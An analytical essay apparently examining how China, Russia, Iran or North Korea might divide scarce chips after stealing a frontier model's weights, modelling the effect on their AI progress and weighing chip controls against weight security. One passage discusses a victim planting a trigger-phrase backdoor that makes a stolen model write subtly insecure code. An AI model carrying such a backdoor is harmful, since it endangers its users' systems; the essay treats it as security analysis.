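Most of Beijing's policy tools affect which chips people buy and where they put them. Companies needed its approval to buy Nvidia's H200s, and state-backed computing centres have to use Chinese chips, according to Sinolytics. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by as much as half. Luong notes that data centres in those regions still ran at 20% to 30% of capacity in 2025, so subsidies can evidently get data centres built without ensuring that they are well used.

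Idle capacity would be the easiest for Beijing to claim for a stolen model. But many data centres in western China do general-purpose computing and storage, as Sinolytics points out, so much of the spare capacity may not be AI chips. The low figure also predates the 2026 shortage.

Getting a company to give up chips it is already using would be harder. Pangyue Cheng (2025) found that local governments steer AI companies mainly with financial support, not commands. Compensating a company would be expensive, because a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips sells for about $2.8 million in China and $600,000 elsewhere, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

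Shareholdings wouldn't give the Chinese government much control either. WireScreen traced a combined 18.1% of Moonshot's Beijing company to 18 government bodies. The largest of these holders, the national pension fund, had 7.4%.

Beijing can be more forceful when it thinks national security is at stake. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models. Officials at those meetings raised the idea of making the leakage or theft of AI technology an offence under the National Security Law. None of this is law yet. Beijing would probably find it easier to forbid a company to release a stolen model than to manage how that company divides its chips from day to day. Without the merged national programme that AI 2027 imagines, companies would still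 make most of those daily decisions.

### Reasons to serve and reasons to reserve

Companies have strong reasons to use their chips to serve models to users. Caixin Global (2025) reported 172 million monthly users for ByteDance's Doubao in December 2025. The later count from 80,000 Hours is more than twice as high, and Alibaba is competing for the same users. A company that kept a better model off the market would risk losing users to its rivals.

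Serving users also has some research value because it produces data. Luong argues that models working in factories collect specialised data that nobody could gather from the web and that developers can use to improve the next model. However, China's data security law limits how far companies can share personal data, so much of the benefit would stay with the company that ran the service.

A government's reasons to reserve chips have more to do with control. Cheung and Wang explain that government, financial and military users need the weights themselves to run a model offline on classified data, where no foreign provider can cut them off. Stolen weights would meet that need as well as weights trained domestically.

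Such users wouldn't need many chips. Suppose 100,000 officials each used 10 million tokens per day through agents, as much as customers of Tencent's WorkBuddy. Extrapolating from DeepSeek's service, one H100 could process 158 million tokens per day for a model with 100 billion active parameters. The officials would then need about 6,300 H100s, well under 1% of the chips inside China.

The state doesn't always favour research over serving, though. Beijing's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 organised its AI policy around widespread adoption, and Luong reports that the government subsidises customers' use of models. A ministry that wanted to reserve chips for research would be arguing against official policy. Companies, meanwhile, sometimes put research ahead of customers, as Z.ai seems to have done when it cut its coding subscriptions.

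### What secrecy would do to the serving load

With no public case of a state hiding a stolen frontier model, the effects of secrecy are a matter of reasoning.

Offering the stolen model as a public service would give the victim a chance to recognise it. The victim's engineers could ask both models the same unusual questions and compare the answers, and they might have trained their model to give a few odd responses for this purpose. Outsiders soon noticed that Cursor's Composer 2 was based on Kimi, which suggests that a disguise may not last. But a resemblance might not prove theft, because a Chinese thief could attribute it to distillation. American companies already accuse Chinese developers of training on their models' outputs.

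If the victim did prove theft, Washington could retaliate by cutting off chips, but it has had less left to cut off since its licensing rule for chips rented abroad took effect on 19 November 2026. Chip sellers have gone further and told neoclouds, which rent out AI chips, to drop Chinese customers altogether, according to Singh in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*.

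The thief would also have to worry about hidden flaws. For example, the victim could have trained the model to write subtly insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears in its input. Running the model offline would stop it from sending secrets abroad but would not stop it from writing insecure code. Tests would help, but they might never include the phrase that triggers the flaw. Such flaws would do the most harm to military and intelligence users, who are also the users who most want an offline model.

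These worries would keep the number of users small, but secrecy would also reduce the number of chips saved on training. If Beijing trusted only one developer, with a tenth of the country's training compute, the saving on final training runs would fall from about 15,000 H100-equivalents to about 1,500. Serving 100,000 officials who had not used agents before would take about four times that many. Serving 10,000 would take about 630 and leave a net saving of roughly 900. In both cases the net change would be less than 1% of the chips inside China.

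Passing the stolen model off as a domestic one would remove the limit on users. Demand could then reach the 0.7 million chips that IDC's market would need, or more. The company that claimed the model would have to explain a sudden improvement with no training run that could account for it, and many engineers would have to keep the secret. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent might well refuse, because American sanctions could damage their business abroad.

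A safer option would be to train a domestic model on the stolen model's answers and serve the domestic one instead. The stolen weights would stay out of public view, and each token would take no more compute than on any other Chinese model of the same size. This seems the most likely course for China.

### Russia has a training programme but few chips

Nvidia stopped supplying Russia almost immediately after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, according to RFE/RL (2025). www1.ru's *AI Market in Russia Lacks Video Cards* (2025) puts the number of GPUs in Russian data centres at about 10,000. It quotes a vice president of Rostelecom, a telecoms company, who says the market needs 70,000 by 2030. The website is minor and quotes people whose companies sell computing capacity, so its figures are only a rough guide.

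Rental prices allow a crude check on the number of chips. Kommersant's *ИИ разгоняет ускорители* (2026) puts the Russian market for renting dedicated GPU servers at 17 billion roubles. At one provider, the average bill for AI work in early 2025 was about 1.4 million roubles a month, and a company typically used two to eight cards. If that provider is typical and the 17 billion roubles is an annual figure, about 1,000 customers were renting 2,000 to 8,000 cards. Some of those cards are small, and the estimate excludes chips that Sberbank and Yandex own for their own use.

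The most popular AI chips in Russia are Nvidia's A100 and H100. An A100 does about a third as much arithmetic as an H100, so a mix of 10,000 of these chips is equivalent to between 3,200 and 10,000 H100s. China has at least 180 times as many at home.

Even with 10,000 H100s working on nothing else, Russia would need about seven years to repeat GPT-6 Astra's training run. It could complete a pre-training run the size of V4-Pro's in 5 to 11 weeks, but only by taking all of those chips from their current users.

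CNews' *Что происходит на российском рынке ИИ-инфраструктуры* (2026) reports that most Russian demand is for running trained models, not for large clusters. An executive at the cloud company Cloud.ru told Kommersant that about a year earlier, much of the load had been experiments and training on small datasets.

The table assumes that Russia uses a third of its chips for research and training, which is a guess, and that a theft replaces only final training runs (f = 0.12). The last column shows how many people could use the stolen model on the freed chips, at WorkBuddy's rate of 10 million tokens a day.

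| State | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Research and training | Freed by the theft | Heavy agent users on the freed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 1.8 million at home | 128,000 | 15,000 | 240,000 |
| Russia | 3,200 to 10,000 | 1,100 to 3,300 | 130 to 400 | 2,000 to 6,300 |
| Hypothetical state with no training programme | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Russia's best prospect for more chips may be China. Sberbank's chief executive said in May that he hoped to run GigaChat, the bank's AI model, on Chinese chips. But ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are competing for the same supply, according to Reuters' *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model* (2026). For now Sberbank relies partly on stockpiled Western GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware.

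Many of the cards Russia has are poorly suited to a frontier model. Kommersant's *Спрос на ИТ-инфраструктуру с графическими процессорами вырос в России в 6 раз* reports that entry-level cards are plentiful, while powerful cards for training large models are scarce. At the provider in the price check, 46% of demand for GPU servers was for configurations with no more than 24 gigabytes of memory. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up about 1,500 gigabytes, even at 4 bits per weight.

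*Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) describes GigaChat as a niche product mainly for the state sector, so Russian officials would be natural users of a stolen model. But Russian rules keep foreign GPUs out of important state systems, and Russia has no domestic equivalent. *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (CNews, 2026) reports that in October a government working group proposed an exception to these rules that would last until Russian chips catch up.

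The need for secrecy would probably limit Russia less than China, because Washington has already cut off most of what it could threaten to withhold. Russian companies increasingly adapt open models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian AI accelerates but sanctions leave it trailing global leaders*, and many of the best open models are Chinese and free. A stolen model would therefore help Russia only to the extent that it was better than the best open model Russia could run.

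### Iran and North Korea would have little to divide

Sanctions block Nvidia from selling to Iranian companies (The National, 2025). Iran's vice president for science, Hossein Afshin, said his office had spent a significant part of its resources for the Iranian year ending in March 2025 on GPUs. He said 12 universities and nearly 20 companies were connected to the office's AI platform (CISTC, *VP: Robust AI infrastructure put in place in Iran*). He also promised a national "GPU farm" for training (Iran Daily, *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*). He didn't give the number of chips in either announcement, and a platform with a few dozen institutional users doesn't suggest a large number.

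Iran already makes some use of frontier models without supplying any chips. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) describes Iranian hackers using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to research targets, write malicious software and compose phishing messages. These models run on American companies' chips, and the companies can monitor and close the hackers' accounts. With stolen weights, the hackers could avoid that monitoring, but Iran would have to provide the computing power.

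A hacking unit might need few chips. A hundred H100s could hold five copies of a model with 3 trillion parameters. The earlier illustrative speed of 43 million tokens per chip per day suits a small operator better than DeepSeek's speed does. At that rate, the hundred chips could support about 430 people using agents as heavily as WorkBuddy's customers do.

The same arithmetic would apply to North Korea if its stock were that size. With no training programme to take chips from, the state could supply new users of the stolen model only by taking chips from other users or buying more. A senior engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the compute to run China's largest open models at a scale that would threaten China. For Iran or North Korea, dividing the chips would mean choosing which few hundred people could use the model.

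## Does theft raise the rival's overall rate of progress?

A stolen frontier model would give North Korea a better tool for a few hundred people, but the country has no serious models of its own to improve. China does, so a theft could also change how fast Chinese models improve. Whether that counts as faster progress depends on how one defines progress.

### Three meanings of progress

One measure of progress is the best model a state holds. By this measure, theft brings immediate progress if the state has enough chips to load the stolen model, however it divides its remaining chips.

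Progress can also mean how widely people, companies and agencies use AI. American companies make the leading models, yet The Next Web (2026) reports that the United States ranks 24th in the world for AI adoption, at 28.3%, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. A stolen model increases use only if the state finds chips to run it. Even then, the increase might be small, because many users would settle for a cheaper model. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that past a certain level of ability, a low price may attract more users than the best performance.

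Finally, progress can mean how fast the state's own models improve. How the state divides its chips matters most here, because a stolen model can help researchers, but running it for users leaves fewer chips for research.

In its May 2026 essay, Anthropic similarly distinguishes between model intelligence, adoption at home and distribution abroad. It thinks intelligence matters most, but warns that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster at home and selling them cheaply abroad. A government that serves a stolen model widely may therefore know that its research will suffer and still think the decision worthwhile.

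### How much ground would a theft make up?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many standard tests into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. Non-reasoning models had been gaining 6 points a year.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the lag ranging from 4 to 14 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level American models first passed in March.

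Kimi K3 also ranked third in the world that month on a separate index from the firm Artificial Analysis, but by September it had dropped to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that by late November Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47 points on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, and that China's lag could grow to nine months.

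Estimates differ on whether the gap between US and Chinese models is growing. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put DeepSeek's V4-Pro about eight months behind and said China was losing ground. The Decoder noted that Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford found the gap had largely closed.

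China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. China Daily is state-run, but even an accurate figure like this can mislead. In July, Kimi K3's score on Epoch's index was also about 3% below the best American score, a difference equivalent to more than four months of progress.

For a rough calculation, suppose the frontier gains 15 points a year and China is 10 points, or eight months, behind. These are round numbers near the middle of the estimates above.

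Points convert only roughly to months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points. At the recent pace, that gap should equal nearly seven months, but Epoch AI measured a lag of four. A single release can raise the leader's score by many points while adding little to the lag in months.

With these rounded figures, a theft saves China at most eight months. If nobody improved the stolen model, China would again be 10 points behind the frontier after eight months. By then its own developers would have reached the stolen model's level without the theft.

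### A model of the years after a theft

The following illustrative calculation uses the earlier example, in which a stolen model raises the compute used for serving from 60 units to 90 and reduces the compute left for research and training from 40 units to 10.

1. Before the theft, China's models improve by 15 points a year, so they stay 10 points behind.
2. The theft closes the gap.
3. Serving then cuts research compute to a quarter of what it was.
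4. Progress varies with the square root of research compute, so a quarter of the compute gives half the progress, or 7.5 points a year.
5. The frontier pulls away by 7.5 points a year, and the 10-point gap is back after 16 months.

If China kept serving at that level, it would be 20 points behind after 32 months. Its average gap since the theft would then be 10 points, the same as if it had stolen nothing.

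The general formula is:

years until the old gap returns = G ÷ (r × (1 − cᵃ))

- G is the gap before the theft.
- r is the frontier's gain per year.
- c is the fraction of research compute that the state keeps.
- a is the exponent that relates research compute to progress (0.5 for a square root).

The result depends heavily on c. If research keeps half its compute, the gap takes 27 months to return, and if it keeps three quarters, about five years. Losing a tenth would delay China so little that the gap would take 13 years to return, which is too far ahead to trust the model's projection. A modest increase in serving can cancel the compute that a theft saves, as the break-even table showed, without slowing research much.

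The square root is an assumption, and no direct measurement of the exponent seems to exist. An indirect estimate can be derived from *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI Futures Project. It estimates that a thousand times as many top researchers with no more compute would make AI progress only 25 times as fast. That implies an exponent of about 0.47 for talent, since 1,000 to the power of 0.47 is roughly 25. If doubling both talent and compute would double the pace, the two exponents add up to 1, so the exponent for compute is about 0.53.

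According to the essay, OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. In a standard economic model, a company that spends efficiently divides its money between compute and labour in proportion to their exponents, so the exponent for compute would be 0.86. That is probably too high, because much of OpenAI's compute serves customers.

| Assumption about compute and progress | Exponent (a) | China's gain per year | Old gap returns after |
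|---|---|---|---|
| Weak effect | 0.25 | 10.6 points | 27 months |
| Square root | 0.5 | 7.5 points | 16 months |
| Implied by the estimate for talent | 0.53 | 7.2 points | 15 months |
| Implied by OpenAI's spending | 0.86 | 4.6 points | 12 months |
| Progress in proportion to compute | 1 | 3.8 points | 11 months |

All the rows assume that research keeps a quarter of its compute. A state that serves a stolen model this heavily loses what it gained from the theft within about a year, unless compute matters much less than most people in the field believe.

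### Does a lead in compute keep growing?

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals both weights and research secrets but never fully closes the gap. *Why America Wins* attributes this to America's larger share of chips. It estimates that in 2024 America had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it projects that those shares will hold through 2027. Ideas leak quickly between companies and countries, so neither side can get far ahead on ideas alone. Extra researchers can't make up for missing chips, because they need chips to test their ideas.

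The argument about testing is sound, but AI Futures Project takes it too far in saying that a Chinese advantage in talent would hardly matter. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that China has two to four times America's talent. With an exponent of 0.47, four times the talent would nearly double China's pace. America's fivefold advantage in compute would multiply its own pace by about 2.4, so America would be only about a quarter faster than China. The essay argues more convincingly that China may have no such advantage in talent, since America recruits researchers from all over the world.

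The essay also stresses the importance of pooling compute in one project. It puts DeepSeek at barely 1% of the world's advanced compute and OpenAI at 5% to 10%. In the scenario, China pools 10% in a national project. By the square-root rule, that would make DeepSeek's research about three times as fast, a bigger effect than the halving in the example above, but it would take compute away from every other Chinese developer.

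Anthropic claims that the lead grows by itself because a company with more compute runs more experiments and finds more ways to improve its models, and each improvement lets it do more with the same compute. This cycle speeds up as AI systems take over more of the research. Anthropic thinks that with stricter controls on chips and distillation, America could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

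Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis from early 2025, noted that companies selling closed models, including Anthropic, have an obvious business interest in holding back Chinese challengers. Rhodium doubted that America could stop rivals from free-riding on its research, but it agreed with Anthropic that better algorithms complement large amounts of compute rather than replace them. Coming from a sceptic, that agreement is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own claim.

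Measurements don't show China falling steadily further behind since 2023, as it should have if the lead compounded strongly. Anthropic says Chinese developers kept up through smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation. That may be right, but it makes the claim of a compounding lead hard to test, because loopholes can explain any year in which the gap doesn't grow.

Washington's November rule on rented chips should provide a better test, since it closes one of the loopholes. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times, attributes both claims to unnamed people familiar with the companies.

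A developer that takes twice as long between equally large improvements has halved its pace, which by the square-root rule means it would have lost three quarters of its research compute. That is plausible for Moonshot, which rents most readily from overseas providers, but the slowdown is a forecast from inside the company, and Moonshot's next release could be a bigger step than usual. The US curbs on overseas computing have also barely begun to take effect. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already renting to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

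In the illustrative model, compounding would leave China somewhat worse off. If China's pace started at 7.5 points a year and fell by a further fifth each year, the gap would return after 14 months instead of 16, and the difference would grow in later years.

### Can imitation, efficiency and talent make up for chips?

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) makes a case for China's resilience that has little to do with theft. Gul argues that the American frontier is largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models, so China stays in the race if one or two fail. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But popularity there partly reflects price, so it isn't good evidence about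 the frontier.

A stronger example is LongCat 2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan trained entirely on Chinese chips, according to Gul. If other developers can do the same with larger models, China has more research compute than the earlier sections assumed, but serving a stolen model on domestic chips would also take more compute away from research.

Chinese developers also get more out of the chips they have. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model it released in November, match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. Even if this is true, American developers can use the same methods, and Rhodium Group expects them to respond to such advances by building bigger models on their much larger supply of chips.

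Imitation changes the model more than efficiency does. Part of China's progress comes from copying what the leaders have already worked out, which the calculation so far has left out, and a developer that has just caught up has less to copy. Suppose China gains 10 points a year from its own research, plus half a point a year for every point it is behind. When it is 10 points behind, imitation adds 5 points, so China gains 15 points a year, the same as the frontier.

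After a theft, the 5 points from imitation disappear. Even if running the stolen model takes no chips from research, the gap reopens, returning halfway to its earlier size after about 17 months. If research keeps only a quarter of its compute, the gap passes 10 points after 17 months and levels off at 20. Imitation therefore limits how far a state can fall behind, but it also makes the gains from theft fade even when the state diverts no chips from research.

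### Serve the model, reserve it or mix the two

The table compares three strategies, starting from 60 units for serving and 40 for research and training. In the mixed and reserved cases, the stolen model makes research 10% faster after allowing for the chips that run it, close to the modest speed-up estimated earlier. When serving takes 90 units, research is assumed to have too few chips to benefit.

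| Strategy | Serving | Research and training | Old gap returns, without imitation | Old gap returns, with imitation | Eventual gap, with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve widely | 90 | 10 | 16 months | 17 months | 20 points |
| Mix the two | 80 | 20 | 36 months | 28 months | 14 points |
| Reserve for research | 60 | 40 | never | never | 8 points |

In the version without imitation, a state that reserves the stolen model for researchers gains 16.5 points a year and overtakes the frontier, which isn't believable for a country with a fraction of America's chips. In the version with imitation, which seems closer to the truth, reserving the model leaves China 8 points behind in the long run instead of 10. Those 2 points amount to less than two months of progress, and they last only while the stolen model helps researchers more than China's own models would.

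Serving the stolen model widely gives users much more AI for a year or two but leaves China's own models permanently further behind. Under the mixed strategy, users get a third more compute than before, and two years later China is still closer to the frontier than it would have been without the theft.

If the state served the model widely for four months and then returned the chips to research, it would lose only about 2.5 points in the simpler version. That plan might suit a government facing a crisis.

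### Would China lose the skill of training models?

Chinese developers that depend on stolen models could become worse at making their own. Anthropic cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that Chinese developers use distillation to avoid investing in their own data pipelines (the systems that collect, clean and select training data). But data pipelines are only one part of training, and these companies still design and train their own models. Moonshot has said that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, not from distillation.

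Stealing weights could weaken a developer's ability to train its own models more than distillation would, because it lets the developer skip pre-training altogether. If frontier training runs grow fivefold each year, a developer that skipped a year and then tried to keep pace would face a run 25 times as large as its last one. Engineers learn to keep large runs going by working on them, and some would leave if they had nothing to train.

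Secrecy would give China some protection here, because most of its developers wouldn't know about the theft and would keep training their own models. A national project like the one in AI 2027 would be more exposed, since everyone in it could stop training at once.

Planning on a second theft is dangerous because it may fail. Suppose the state stops its own research after the first theft and expects to steal another model a year later. If the second theft works, the state is level with the frontier at month 12 and 7.5 points behind at month 18. If it fails, the state is 15 points behind at month 12. If it then needs six months to get its training programme working again, it is 22.5 points, or a year and a half, behind at month 18.

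With a chance q of success, the expected gap at month 18 is:

22.5 − 15q

The second theft would need more than an 83% chance of success to beat the 10-point gap of a state that had never stolen anything. Few intelligence agencies could promise those odds, especially after the victim has discovered the first theft and tightened its security. Even a theft certain to succeed would be worse than the mixed strategy in the simpler version, where that strategy leaves the state about 5 points behind at month 18. In the harsher version, the mixed strategy with imitation leaves the state about 8 points behind, roughly the same as a successful second theft.

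The recent trouble with distillation is the closest real case. In September, Anthropic said it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation campaigns. American companies then got better at blocking these campaigns. According to The Business Times, one of the people who spoke to Reuters said this was partly why Z.ai's new flagship, GLM-5.5, was delayed. Z.ai evidently still had enough skill to release GLM-5.4, which was built on an existing model.

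Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would slow updates to existing models in the near term, while losing remote access to chips would hurt the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

Moonshot turned to Google's and Meta's models when OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to distil, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report. A state that steals weights has fewer alternatives, because only a few companies have a frontier model worth stealing.

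### Chip controls and weight security

*Why America Wins* says that for people who care about the race with China, nothing matters more than enforcing chip sanctions. That advice is reasonable if the concern is how fast China's own models improve or how widely China uses AI. Moving China's commercial market to a large stolen model would take around 0.7 million H100s, and every chip China can't get makes it harder to both serve models and do research.

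Chip controls do much less against a thief who needs few chips. About 20 H100s can hold a model with 3 trillion parameters, and 3,000 to 9,000 could run 30,000 research agents. No plausible export rule would bring China's stock down to that level. According to GSMinfo, the November rule starts at the equivalent of 750 H100s. That is enough for 39 copies of such a model. A hacking unit or a weapons laboratory could do its work with far fewer chips, so the only effective defence is to keep the weights from being stolen.

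Tighter chip controls make model weights more valuable to steal. A theft today saves China about eight months. If controls gave America the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants, a theft would save one and a half to three times as much. Controls would also encourage China to keep the stolen model for researchers, soldiers and spies, because it would have too few chips to serve many other people. Restricting chips without protecting weights would deny China the commercial benefits of a theft but leave most of the military ones.

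Security alone would not limit China's progress if it had all the chips it wanted. China could then train models near the frontier and serve them to everyone, so it would have little reason to steal.

Companies need to protect a model's weights only until Chinese developers can make an equally good model themselves. While China is eight months behind, a model that is already eight months old when stolen gives them no advantage. If the lead grew to two years, companies would have to protect each model for two years.
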